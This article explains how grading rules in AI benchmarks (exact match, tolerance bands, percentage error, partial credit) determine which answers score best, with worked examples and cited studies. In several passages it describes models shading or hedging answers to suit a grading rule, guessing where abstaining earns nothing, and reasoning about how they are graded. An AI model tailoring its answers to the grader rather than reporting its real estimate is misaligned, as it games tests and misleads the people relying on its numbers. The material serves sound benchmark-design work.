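# Partial credit grading in AI evaluations and the answers it rewards

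## Why graders give partial credit, and how a grading rule shapes answers

People measure AI systems largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a reference answer. A grader, usually a short program or another language model, compares the system's reply with the reference and assigns a mark. The simplest grading rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Many benchmarks also give partial credit, a grade between zero and full marks, for an answer that is wrong but close, or only partly right. Developers use the same kinds of rules in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

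Two models with the same knowledge can earn different marks because one happens to give the kind of answer the grading rule favours. So it helps to know what a rule favours before interpreting the scores.

### What all-or-nothing grading throws away

Suppose a benchmark describes a patient who has just arrived at an emergency department. It asks how many days the patient will stay in hospital and how urgent the case is on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The records show a stay of four days and a level of 2.

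The length of stay is a numeric answer, while the urgency level is ordinal. The model picks it from levels that have a fixed order but no known distance between them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) treats triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, as a choice among five ordered classes.

Under all-or-nothing grading, a near miss such as "five days" gets zero, just as "fifty" does. Triage level 3 gets the same zero as level 5, which would send a seriously ill patient to the back of the queue. Averaging over hundreds of questions doesn't recover the difference, because a model that is nearly always one level off gets the same score as one that is nearly always three levels off.

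The same loss occurs in tasks with several parts. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. The guide recommends partial credit so that the results show this agent is better than one that fails immediately. In *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial skill, some questions have several correct options. Every model's score rose when graders gave half credit for finding only some of them, which suggests that the models had more often missed correct options than picked wrong ones, a pattern that strict grading had hidden.

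Exact matching sometimes marks correct answers wrong. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench that required "96.124991…" and penalized "96.12". Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and several other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup. Rounding explains only part of that increase, and nobody could have told how much from the original score.

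### The case for strictness

Strict grading still has advantages. A program that checks for an exact match is fast, cheap and reproducible. In some work, a nearly correct answer is also useless. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a Databricks benchmark of 133 questions about a century of U.S. Treasury bulletins, enforces strict correctness on the grounds that real financial work requires that precision.

Strict grading also rules out some ways to score without doing the task properly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a test that required an exact count and gave no credit for close answers. A model that recognized only the rough size of the number could not earn marks for that, and a model that always gave the same number would have been right at only one length in the test. Any credit for closeness would have let both models score higher.

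*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of Vietnam's school-leaving exam in which each question contains four statements to judge. Getting none, one, two, three or all four right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. Three right therefore earns 0.50 points, while proportional credit would give 0.75 and all-or-nothing grading would give 0. If the statements are true-or-false, a candidate who tosses a coin for each would average 0.50 points per question under proportional credit and about 0.31 under the official scale. The eight language models in the study lost between 0.020 and 0.159 points per question compared with proportional credit, and a model's accuracy did not predict how much it lost.

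All-or-nothing grading also influences how models answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can only help the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model with slightly higher accuracy, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Most popular benchmarks give no credit for declining. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), surveyed leaderboards and found only one evaluation among them that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

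### The common schemes

The table applies the usual alternatives to the patient who stayed four days.

| Scheme | What the model gives | What earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance band | One number | Full marks for anything close enough, say three to five days |
| Direction credit | A change, up or down | If the patient's last stay was two days, some marks for any answer above two |
| Distance credit | One number or level | Full marks for four days, then less the further away the answer is |
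| Range | A lower and an upper limit | Marks if four lies between the limits, usually fewer for a wide range |
| Probability score | A probability for each possible answer | More marks for more probability on four days and, in some scores, on nearby values |

Benchmarks from 2026 use very different grading rules. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), which covers nuclear science, accepts a numeric answer within 15% of the reference. *SleuthBench* (2026), which covers data analysis, accepts one within 5%. Its graders can also label an answer "partial", for instance when it has the right direction but the wrong value, but the headline accuracy counts only fully correct answers. *TerraBench* (2026), which covers Earth-system data, uses distance credit. An answer within the tolerance earns full marks, and the credit halves with each further tolerance width, so an answer two widths from the truth earns 0.5 and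 one three widths away earns 0.25.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) shows how much easier it is to predict the direction of an effect than its size. Models predicted how proposed changes to a machine-learning system would affect its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the proposed changes, but its predictions of the size of the effect had an R² of only 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

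### Belief, and three candidates for the best answer

To see what a rule favours, start from what the answerer thinks. A model that is unsure about the length of stay doesn't have a single number in reserve. It has a belief, in the statistician's sense: a set of probabilities for the possible true answers, also known as a predictive distribution. Say the belief is this:

- one day: 40%
- two days: 25%
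- four days: 20%
- fourteen days, if there are complications: 15%

The mode is the most likely value, here one day. The median is the value at which the probabilities, added up from the shortest stay, first reach one half, here two days. The mean weights each value by its probability, so it is 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.15 × 14 = 3.8 days. The small chance of a 14-day stay raises it. For an ordinal answer, the mode and median work the same way, but the mean is doubtful because nobody has established that the step from level 1 to level 2 equals the step from level 4 to level 5.

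Whether the model should say one, two or 3.8 depends on how the grader will mark the reply. To get the highest expected grade, the model should give the mode of its belief under exact matching, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the error, and the mean if it grows with the square of the error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, a standard work on the subject, complains that people routinely ask forecasters for "some" number and then mark it with "some" error measure. Forecasters told only to "give your best prediction" may report different summaries of their beliefs, so their marks depend on how they understood "best" as well as on their skill.

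A grader can avoid the choice by asking for the belief itself instead of a single number. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models for a mean and a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a given probability of falling below. Grading such a reply takes a scoring rule, which grades stated probabilities, because a scoring function only grades a single answer against the truth. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it actually believes.

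### Hedging and shading

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that a scoring system could lead a forecaster to engage in "hedging" or "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he thinks will occur. It is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier proposed having forecasters state probabilities and scoring those.

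Hedging means giving an answer that is safe across several possible truths instead of committing to the most likely one. For example, someone might guess that a friend gave a divisive film three stars out of five. The friend either loved or hated the film, so one star and five stars are both likely and three is not, but a guess of three can never be more than two stars off.

Shading means having a definite estimate but reporting a higher or lower number because the grading rule rewards it. For example, a commuter who expects to be home at 6:30 tells the family 6:45, because arriving late causes an argument and arriving early causes no trouble.

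"Hedging" also has a looser meaning. In a discussion hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, the word covers any forecast that gives probabilities for several outcomes instead of naming one, so an honest "70% chance of rain" is a hedge. The narrower meaning is more useful for grading, because a good probability score is supposed to encourage honest probabilities.

One measure in *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, leaves room for hedging. The test has three ordered decisions, from treating the patient on the spot to referring the patient immediately. The measure is the share of patients needing immediate referral whom the model did not send to the lowest level, so a model that chose the middle level for everybody would score 100%. The benchmark also reports strict accuracy and the share of mild cases that the model correctly kept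 at the clinic. The same model would score zero on the share of mild cases.

### Three routes from the rule to the answer

A grading rule that rewards hedging can make a model hedge only if the rule has some way to affect what the model writes.

A prompt can tell the model the grading rule. Gneiting describes the same situation for a forecaster, who learns the scoring function in advance and tailors the answer to it. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". If a prompt says that declining to answer earns 75% of the marks, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When four leading models were given thresholds like this, they declined more often as the threshold rose, but they were still overconfident. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by never answering.

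Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models responded to being offered the option to abstain, and hardly at all to the penalty for a mistake.

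**Developers train the model on the rule.** If answers slightly above the model's real estimate earn more on average, reinforcement learning makes such answers more common, even if no prompt mentions the grading. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong rewards already have a similar side effect, since they do not penalize guessing and often worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

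Developers try several models, prompts or tools and keep whichever scores highest, so a grading rule can shape answers even if no model is told the rule or trained on it. If the rule favours middling answers, developers will keep a prompt that happens to produce them. Kalai and colleagues note that scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. In one experiment, they had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With one point off for each wrong answer, the same change raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

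Selecting forecasters by score can even reward ignorance. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process gave the true mean each day, while an optimist always said 5 and a pessimist always said 0.05, neither having looked at the market. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and had about one-eighteenth of the statistician's average percentage error. Anyone hiring by either measure would have chosen the pessimist.

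A grading rule gives a model no reason to hedge or shade its answers unless it reaches the model by one of these routes. If a researcher collects answers from an existing model without mentioning the grading, and afterwards decides to give half marks for the neighbouring level, that decision changes the marks but not the answers.

Recent models may infer a grading rule that nobody has stated. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its models came to reason more about how a task is rewarded or graded during reinforcement learning. Such a model might fit its answer to the rule it has inferred, even if the actual rule is different.

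Cautious-looking answers can also have causes unrelated to grading. *ALLMTS* (2026) reports that two earlier triage methods, rerun on GPT-5.2, tended to choose ratings near the middle of the scale and to rate patients as more urgent than they were. The paper attributes this to the methods relying on the model's own medical knowledge rather than written triage rules. Frequent middle answers are therefore weak evidence that a grading rule produced them.

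## Working out which answer a grading rule rewards

A benchmark designer can use a short calculation to work out which answer a grading rule rewards before any model has answered a question. The calculation requires only the rule and a belief about how likely each answer is to be correct.

1. List the possible true answers and the probability the answerer gives to each.
2. List the candidate answers. Include values that lie between the possible truths, because some rules reward those.
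3. Write down the grade each candidate would earn against each possible truth.
4. Multiply each grade by the probability of that truth, then add up the results for each candidate. The sum is the candidate's expected grade.

A grading rule rewards most the answer with the highest expected grade or, if the rule measures error, the lowest expected error. Statisticians call this answer the Bayes act or Bayes rule.

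### One belief under five rules

Suppose a benchmark question is how many hours a software project will take. The model assigns a probability of 0.4 to 10 hours, 0.3 to 20 hours in case the code needs extra testing, and 0.3 to 100 hours in case someone has to redesign it.

Under exact matching, an answer's expected grade is its probability of being right. So 10 hours earns 0.4 on average, 20 and 100 hours earn 0.3 each, and any other answer earns nothing.

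Absolute error is the distance between the answer and the truth. The full calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Error if truth is 10 (0.4) | Error if truth is 20 (0.3) | Error if truth is 100 (0.3) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 + 3 + 27 = 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 4 + 0 + 24 = 28 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 12 + 6 + 18 = 36 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 36 + 24 + 0 = 60 |

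The answer with the highest expected score is now 20. Moving from 10 to 20 adds ten hours of error if the truth is 10, which has probability 0.4, and removes ten hours otherwise. Each further hour above 20 adds error with probability 0.7 and removes it with probability 0.3.

Squared error penalizes large misses much more heavily, so the possible 100-hour project has more influence. An answer of 40 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.4 × 30² + 0.3 × 20² + 0.3 × 60² = 360 + 120 + 1,080 = 1,560. The rule therefore rewards an answer of 40 most, even though the model assigns zero probability to the project taking 40 hours.

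The last two rules measure the error as a proportion. One divides it by the truth, which gives the usual percentage error. An answer of 10 then has an expected error of 0.3 × 10/20 + 0.3 × 90/100 = 0.15 + 0.27 = 0.42. The other divides it by the answer, which favours large answers because they increase the divisor. An answer of 100 has an expected error of 0.4 × 90/100 + 0.3 × 80/100 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, while an answer of 10 has 0.3 × 10/10 + 0.3 × 90/10 = 3.00.

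The next table compares the five rules, with the best result for each in bold. Higher is better for exact matching and lower is better for the rest.

| Answer | Exact match | Absolute error | Squared error | Error ÷ truth | Error ÷ answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.40** | 30 | 2,460 | **0.42** | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.30 | **28** | 1,960 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| 40 | 0 | 36 | **1,560** | 1.68 | 0.90 |
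| 100 | 0.30 | 60 | 5,160 | 4.80 | **0.60** |

The same belief therefore justifies an answer of 10, 20, 40 or 100, depending on the rule.

Details of the marking can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the grader deducts 0.02 from a full mark of 1 for each hour of absolute error, but never goes below zero, an answer of 10 scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average, and an answer of 20 scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.62. The highest-scoring answer drops from 20 to 10 because every error of 50 hours or more now scores zero, so the 100-hour possibility no longer affects the choice between small answers. The calculation needs to be redone whenever a floor or a cap is added.

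### General results

Working out the rewarded answer for only one set of probabilities can be misleading. In the example, exact matching and percentage error both reward answering 10 hours, but only by coincidence. If the model instead gave 100 hours a probability of 0.4 and 10 hours a probability of 0.3, exact matching would reward 100 and percentage error would still reward 10.

Gneiting gives results that hold for any belief the answerer might have. A scoring function, or grading rule, is consistent for a summary of that belief, such as the mean, if reporting the summary always gives the best expected score. For a function S that measures error, this means E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every possible answer x, where t is the summary, Y is the unknown truth, and the expectation E uses the answerer's belief. The function is strictly consistent if no other answer does as well.

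Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Penalizing errors more heavily in one direction moves the answer with the best expected score to another quantile. If each hour of underestimation is penalized three times as much as each hour of overestimation, that answer is the 75th percentile, which is 100 hours for the software project. This rule rewards the model for shading its answer upwards, which is sometimes what the designer wants.

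Percentage error has a less obvious target. Dividing the error by the truth is the same as giving each possible truth a weight of one over its size. The best-paying answer is therefore the median of a reweighted belief, in which each probability is first divided by the value it belongs to. For the software project:

- 10 hours: 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.040, or 69% of the total weight
- 20 hours: 0.3 ÷ 20 = 0.015, or 26%
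- 100 hours: 0.3 ÷ 100 = 0.003, or 5%

Ten hours has more than half the weight, so it is the weighted median. Dividing the error by the submitted answer has the opposite effect, because it amounts to multiplying each probability by its number of hours. The weights become 10%, 15% and 75%, and the weighted median is 100 hours. Squaring the percentage error still favors low answers. With this belief, the answer with the best expected score is about 12 hours under squared percentage error, compared with 40 under ordinary squared error.

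Percentage error favors low answers because an answer that is too low can never be more than 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. Gneiting warns that percentage error tends to support "severe underforecasts" and suggests that organizations reconsider using it. In surveys of businesses published in 1995, 2006 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

Designers usually choose percentage error because the questions differ in scale. An error of five hours matters more on a ten-hour project than on a thousand-hour one. Other rules account for scale without favoring low answers. The absolute difference between the logarithms of the answer and the truth is consistent for the median, so it rewards 20 in the example. To reward the mean, a designer can use the QLIKE function, which is y/x − log(y/x) − 1 for an answer x and a truth y. *Statistical Inference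 for Score Decompositions* (2026), which builds on Gneiting's framework, includes QLIKE among the functions consistent for the mean.

AI developers also use error divided by the true value as a training reward. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) uses it to train a chart-reading model, with marks that fall smoothly from 1 to 0 and a tolerance threshold of 0.02. Because the marks can't go below zero, the result for plain percentage error doesn't apply, and the answer this kind of reward favors has to be calculated separately.

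Some scores depend on more than the answer and the truth. SEEPS, which weather researchers often use to judge rain forecasts, including those from machine-learning models, also depends on how much rain a place usually gets. It belongs to a family of scores designed so that every constant forecast earns the same expected score under the local climate. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, worked out which forecasts earn the highest expected score in this family. They found that SEEPS can favour much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the forecaster's belief about tomorrow's rain is the same. A weather model could therefore raise its score by shifting its forecasts in those directions, without any more information about the weather.

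### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

In Gneiting's simulated market, a pessimist outscored a statistician, which shows how much the ranking of forecasters depends on the rule. Each day's asset price is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each day's variance is 0.20 times the previous day's price, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. The expected price on any day equals that day's variance, which averages 1 over the long run.

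The statistician forecasts the expected price. The optimist always forecasts 5, which is five times the long-run average, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05, which is a twentieth of it. Gneiting later adds Mr. Bayes, who has the same information as the statistician but works out the best-scoring answer for each rule. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days, with percentage error as a proportion, so 1.00 means 100%.

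| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ truth | Error ÷ answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats both constant forecasters only when the grader uses squared error. Even the optimist scores better than the statistician when the grader divides by the answer.

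Mr. Bayes's results show that the statistician's knowledge was not the problem. The price distribution is heavily skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so its median is 0.455 times its mean. Under absolute error, Mr. Bayes reports the median and scores 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. When the grader divides by the answer, he reports 2.366 times the mean.

When he is graded on percentage error, he forecasts a price of 0.0000000001 every day. That forecast is useless, but it is never more than 100% off, while the other forecasters have huge percentage errors on days when the price is close to zero. In this market, the expected percentage error always falls as the forecast gets smaller, so any positive forecast can be beaten by a smaller one.

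### Telling the answerer the rule

Gneiting proposes two remedies. The grader can disclose the scoring function in advance, so that every forecaster can choose the forecast with the best expected score under their beliefs. Or the grader can ask for a specific summary of the forecaster's belief, such as the median, and use a scoring function that is consistent for it.

Disclosing the grading rule works only if the answerer can adapt its answer. Language models don't always adapt when a prompt states the rule, as Moon's results on abstention showed, but a developer who knows the rule can adjust the answer outside the model. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, point out that a model which gives its most likely answer is responding as if it were graded by exact match. They drew 16 answers per question, treated the distribution of those answers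 as the model's belief, and submitted the mean or the median, depending on the rule.

The method lowered errors in Google's PaLM-2 models, but not by much. On a test of how similar two sentences are, scored from 0 to 5, the typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. When the models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, the average absolute error fell from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. These are old models, and the larger ones benefited less, in some cases because their answers varied less. The benefit also depends on the sampled answers reflecting the uncertainty reasonably well. *TRACT* (2025) notes that errors can stay high in a model fine-tuned in the usual way, and describes later work that builds the averaging into the training.

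Disclosing the grading rule can make answers less useful to the people who read them. An estimate of 10 hours, tailored to minimize percentage error, would mislead a manager who wants to set a budget from the average.

### Asking for a named summary

When a prompt asks for the median, readers can tell what the answer means without seeing the grading rule. For example, in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how much a proposed change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, would improve an AI system. The prompt asks for the "conditional median (q50)" of the gain, where q50 is the 50% quantile, and the model returns it in a field called "primary_gain_q50". The researchers measured accuracy by mean absolute error, which rewards reporting the median, and used a separate measure for how well the predictions ranked the proposals.

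The wording matters in one of the tests, which is about how fast a model generates text. A change that harms the model's output too much counts as a speed of zero. A change might have a 70% chance of adding 5 tokens per second and a 30% chance of being disqualified, which would lower the speed by 100. The median gain is +5 and the mean is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 100 = −26.5. A model asked only for its "best prediction" could defend either number, but scoring by absolute error would penalize a model that gave the mean.

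Software can ensure that each summary statistic is scored by the rule that matches it. *modelimportance* (2026), a package that measures how much each model contributes to a combined forecast, requires a label on every submitted number. It scores numbers labelled "mean" by squared error and those labelled "median" by absolute error.

If the summary and the rule don't match, a forecaster with a wrong belief can beat one with a correct one. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulate products that fail after three random stages. Two of their forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know how long the first two stages took. The third stage lasts one month on average, with many short waits and a few long ones. Hannah knows this, but Penny thinks the average is half a month.

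Suppose a grader asks both forecasters for the mean and scores them by absolute error. Hannah adds 1 month for the last stage and Penny adds 0.5. Hannah's average error is 0.74 months and Penny's is 0.71, so Penny wins. If the grader asks for medians instead and keeps the same scoring function, Hannah adds 0.69 months and Penny adds 0.35. Their average errors are then 0.69 and 0.76, so Hannah, the better-informed forecaster, wins.

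A mismatch can also appear after grading, when someone uses a summary statistic for a purpose it doesn't fit. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predicted medians as the reward for a model that learns to propose improvements to other models. They specify in their prompt that the number is not a "best-case result, confidence score, or expected utility", but their stated goal is to maximize the expected gain, which is a mean. Suppose a proposal has a 70% chance of gaining 5 points and a 30% chance of losing 20. Its median is +5 and its mean is −2.5, so a reward based on medians would rank it above a guaranteed gain of 3 points. In real training runs, the trained model's proposals still did better on average than those of the comparison models. The mismatch didn't ruin the method, though it could matter more for changes that occasionally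 fail badly.

A single answer often can't score best under two grading rules. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates by both squared error and percentage error, which Gneiting calls an impossible task because the two rules reward different estimates. He suggests that a contest with several such rules should accept a separate answer for each. Designers of a benchmark that reports both absolute and squared error could likewise ask for a median for the first and a mean for the second.

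Sometimes nobody knows which summary the users need. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes this problem at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which asked forecasters for a single maximum temperature without saying which summary it should be. A team there started from the errors the public would tolerate. It preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. It also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C.

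Absolute error conflicts with the first preference and squared error conflicts with the second. The team chose Huber loss, which squares small errors and penalizes larger ones in proportion to their size. With a cut-off of 3°C, it satisfies both preferences. The answer that scores best under Huber loss approaches the median as the cut-off shrinks and the mean as it grows. The same approach would suit a benchmark designer who can say which mistakes are worse but has no view on means and medians.

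### When the choice makes no difference

Many grading rules reward the same answer under certain conditions. Gneiting cites a 1969 result by the economist Clive Granger that gives one set of these conditions. The belief must be continuous, symmetric and single-peaked, like a bell curve, so that its mean, median and mode coincide. The penalty must depend only on the size of the error and never fall as the error grows. The centre of the belief then minimises the expected penalty under absolute error, squared error, Huber loss and any other rule of this kind. A related result does not require the belief to be continuous or single-peaked if the penalty is convex, meaning that each extra unit of error adds at least as much penalty as the last. Absolute and squared error are both convex.

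Beliefs about many of the quantities in benchmarks fail the symmetry condition. Durations, prices and populations, for example, can't go below zero but can be many times larger than expected, so beliefs about them tend to have a long upper tail. A designer who doesn't know the models' beliefs can run the calculation on a few plausible ones, including a skewed one and one with two peaks. If the answer with the highest expected score barely changes between rules, the designer can safely choose any of them. This is often the case when the models are nearly certain, because all the plausible answers are then close together.

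Percentage errors fail the condition on the rule, so they can reward an off-center answer even when the model's belief is symmetric. Suppose the belief peaks at 100 and falls in a straight line to zero at 50 and 150. Absolute and squared error both reward answering 100. Dividing the absolute error by the truth rewards about 95, and dividing it by the answer rewards about 104. A tolerance band satisfies the condition if its width is fixed, but not if its width is a percentage of the truth.

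## Setting a tolerance band for numeric answers

A tolerance band gives full marks to any number close enough to the true value and no marks to any other. Answers with rounding or small reading errors can still get full marks, and a designer can explain the rule in one sentence. But the answer with the highest expected score depends on the width of the band and on whether that width is a fixed distance, such as two hours, or a percentage of the true value.

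### What a fixed band rewards

Suppose an answer passes if it lies within a distance c of the truth. The expected grade of an answer x is then the probability, under the answerer's beliefs, that the truth lies between x − c and x + c. The answer with the highest expected grade is the centre of the interval of width 2c that contains the most probability.

In the software project from the previous section, the model gave 10 hours a probability of 0.4, 20 hours a probability of 0.3 and 100 hours a probability of 0.3.

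| Band | Best-paying answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 hours | 10 (or anything from 8 to 12) | 0.4 |
| ±5 hours | 15 | 0.7 |
| ±45 hours | 55 | 1.0 |

Suppose a model is certain that a project will take either 10 or 20 hours. If answers within two hours of the true value pass, the model scores best by giving the more likely of the two. If answers within five hours pass, it scores best by answering 15, which passes either way even though the model is certain that it's wrong. The wider band gives full marks to an answer that is almost useless to a manager. A band discourages hedging between two values only if they differ by more than twice the allowed error.

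Statisticians call the window that holds the most belief the modal interval. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved that the pass-or-fail band is essentially the only rule that is strictly consistent for the modal interval's centre. A designer can multiply all the marks by a positive constant, or add an amount that depends only on the truth, but any other change produces a rule that rewards a different answer under some beliefs. The proof covers whole-number and continuous quantities. This result is unusual because many rules are consistent for the mean, and many for the median.

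Giving partial credit for answers just outside a tolerance band changes which answers the grading rewards. Suppose the designer of the two-hour band adds half marks for answers up to eight hours off. An answer of 12 now earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, because it gets full marks if the truth is 10 (probability 0.4) and half marks if it is 20 (probability 0.3). An answer of 10 still earns 0.4, so the new rule rewards the model for raising its answer from 10 to 12.

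A narrow band works well when a model's belief is split between two distant values, because it rewards the more likely value instead of a compromise between them. For example, a bar on a chart with two vertical axes might reach 20 on the left axis and 60 on the right. If the model assigns a 55% probability to the left axis being the relevant one, then with a band of ±2, answering 20 scores 0.55 on average and answering 60 scores 0.45. Answering 38, the mean, would be best under squared error but scores 0 with this band.

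Under the same band, every miss scores the same, however large. If the right-hand axis gave 6,000 instead of 60, the highest-scoring answer would still be 20, with the same 45% risk of failing. The difference would matter a great deal to someone using the number to plan a budget or a drug dose. A benchmark for such uses needs a second measure alongside the pass rate, such as the share of answers that are wrong by a factor of ten or more.

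Very narrow bands also make it hard to find the answer with the highest expected score. A developer could sample many answers from a model, as Lukasik and colleagues did for other rules, and submit the centre of the window that contains the most samples. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) discusses a simulation of this procedure on a distribution with two peaks, one slightly higher than the other. The simulation ran 1,000 trials at each of six half-widths, from 0.5 down to 0.001. The estimate landed nearer to the higher peak in at most 438 of the 1,000 trials, and the success rate fell once the half-width was below 0.1. A narrow window contains few samples, so which window contains the most depends largely on chance.

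### When the band is a percentage of the truth

Most benchmarks with numeric answers set the band as a percentage, because their questions differ in scale. With tolerance t, an answer x passes if it differs from the truth y by no more than t × y. Equivalently, x passes if the truth lies between x/(1 + t) and x/(1 − t). At a tolerance of 50%, an answer of 100 passes for any truth from 66.7 to 200, so the range extends much further above the answer than below it.

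The upper limit of the window is always (1 + t)/(1 − t) times the lower limit. On a logarithmic scale, the window therefore has the same width wherever it sits, and the earlier result for fixed bands applies. The only difference is that the answer no longer sits at the centre of its own window. On the logarithmic scale, the centre is the geometric mean of the two limits:

√( x/(1 + t) × x/(1 − t) ) = x / √(1 − t²)

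Now suppose the belief is symmetric and single-peaked in logarithms, with median m. The window that holds the most belief is centred on m, so x/√(1 − t²) = m, and the best-paying answer is

x = m × √(1 − t²)

At a tolerance of 5% this is 0.999m. At the 15% that NuclearQAv2 allows it is 0.989m, and at 50% it is 0.866m.

Shading gains little even with the widest of these bands. Suppose m is 100 and the truth has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 1.65 of it (a lognormal belief with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms). With a 50% tolerance, an answer of 100 passes 70.8% of the time and an answer of 86.6 passes 72.8% of the time. With a 5% tolerance, shading adds less than one in a million to the chance of passing. The effect is far smaller than under ordinary percentage error because all misses outside a band score the same.

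The direction of the shading depends on the shape of the belief. If the belief is a bell curve on the ordinary scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the answer most likely to pass with a 5% band is about 103.6. A larger answer passes for a wider range of true values, and near the flat top of the curve this extra width helps more than moving off centre hurts. The gain is again small, with the chance of passing rising from 19.8% to 20.1%.

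A designer can set a wide band without rewarding downward shading by defining it as a ratio. If an answer passes when it is within a factor of 1.5 of the truth in either direction, the answer with the highest expected score under the log-symmetric belief is exactly m. Defining the band as a percentage of the answer, rather than of the truth, rewards shading upward instead, because the highest-scoring answer becomes m/√(1 − t²), or 1.155m at 50%.

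Percentage bands also need a minimum width for true values at or near zero. If the true change in a price is zero, 5% of it is also zero, and an answer of 0.01 fails. A band of "within 5% or 0.1, whichever is larger" would accept it.

### The bands that benchmarks use

ChartQA, a 2022 set of questions about charts, counts a number as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer. Other chart benchmarks adopted the same tolerance, and it is now a convention. It suits charts without printed values, where the reader has to estimate a bar's height from the axis.

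A 5% relative tolerance doesn't suit years. Five percent of 2020 is 101 years, so for a true answer of 2020 the rule accepts anything from 1919 to 2121. A model that answered "2000" to every question about a year would pass whenever the true answer was between 1905 and 2105, which covers most dates on most charts. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to ChartQA with 1,948 questions, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires an exact match for years. The same objection applies to any scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius temperatures or map coordinates, because a percentage of such a number has no useful meaning.

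VSI-Bench tests models' spatial understanding of videos of rooms, with questions such as how large a room is or how far apart two objects are. It grades each numeric answer at ten tolerances instead of one, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points, and averages the results. An answer that is 3% off passes all ten and earns 1.0, one that is 12% off passes eight and earns 0.8, and one that is 47% off passes only the last and earns 0.1. In effect this is distance credit, which falls as the error grows and reaches zero when an answer is off by half or more.

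The average score favors low answers because its wide bands do. An answer that is too low by a factor of 1.8 is 44% off and scores 0.2, while one that is too high by the same factor is 80% off and scores 0. Under the lognormal belief used above, the answer with the highest expected score is about 0.93m. This shift is large enough to matter if developers train a model on this score, and a ratio-based version would avoid it.

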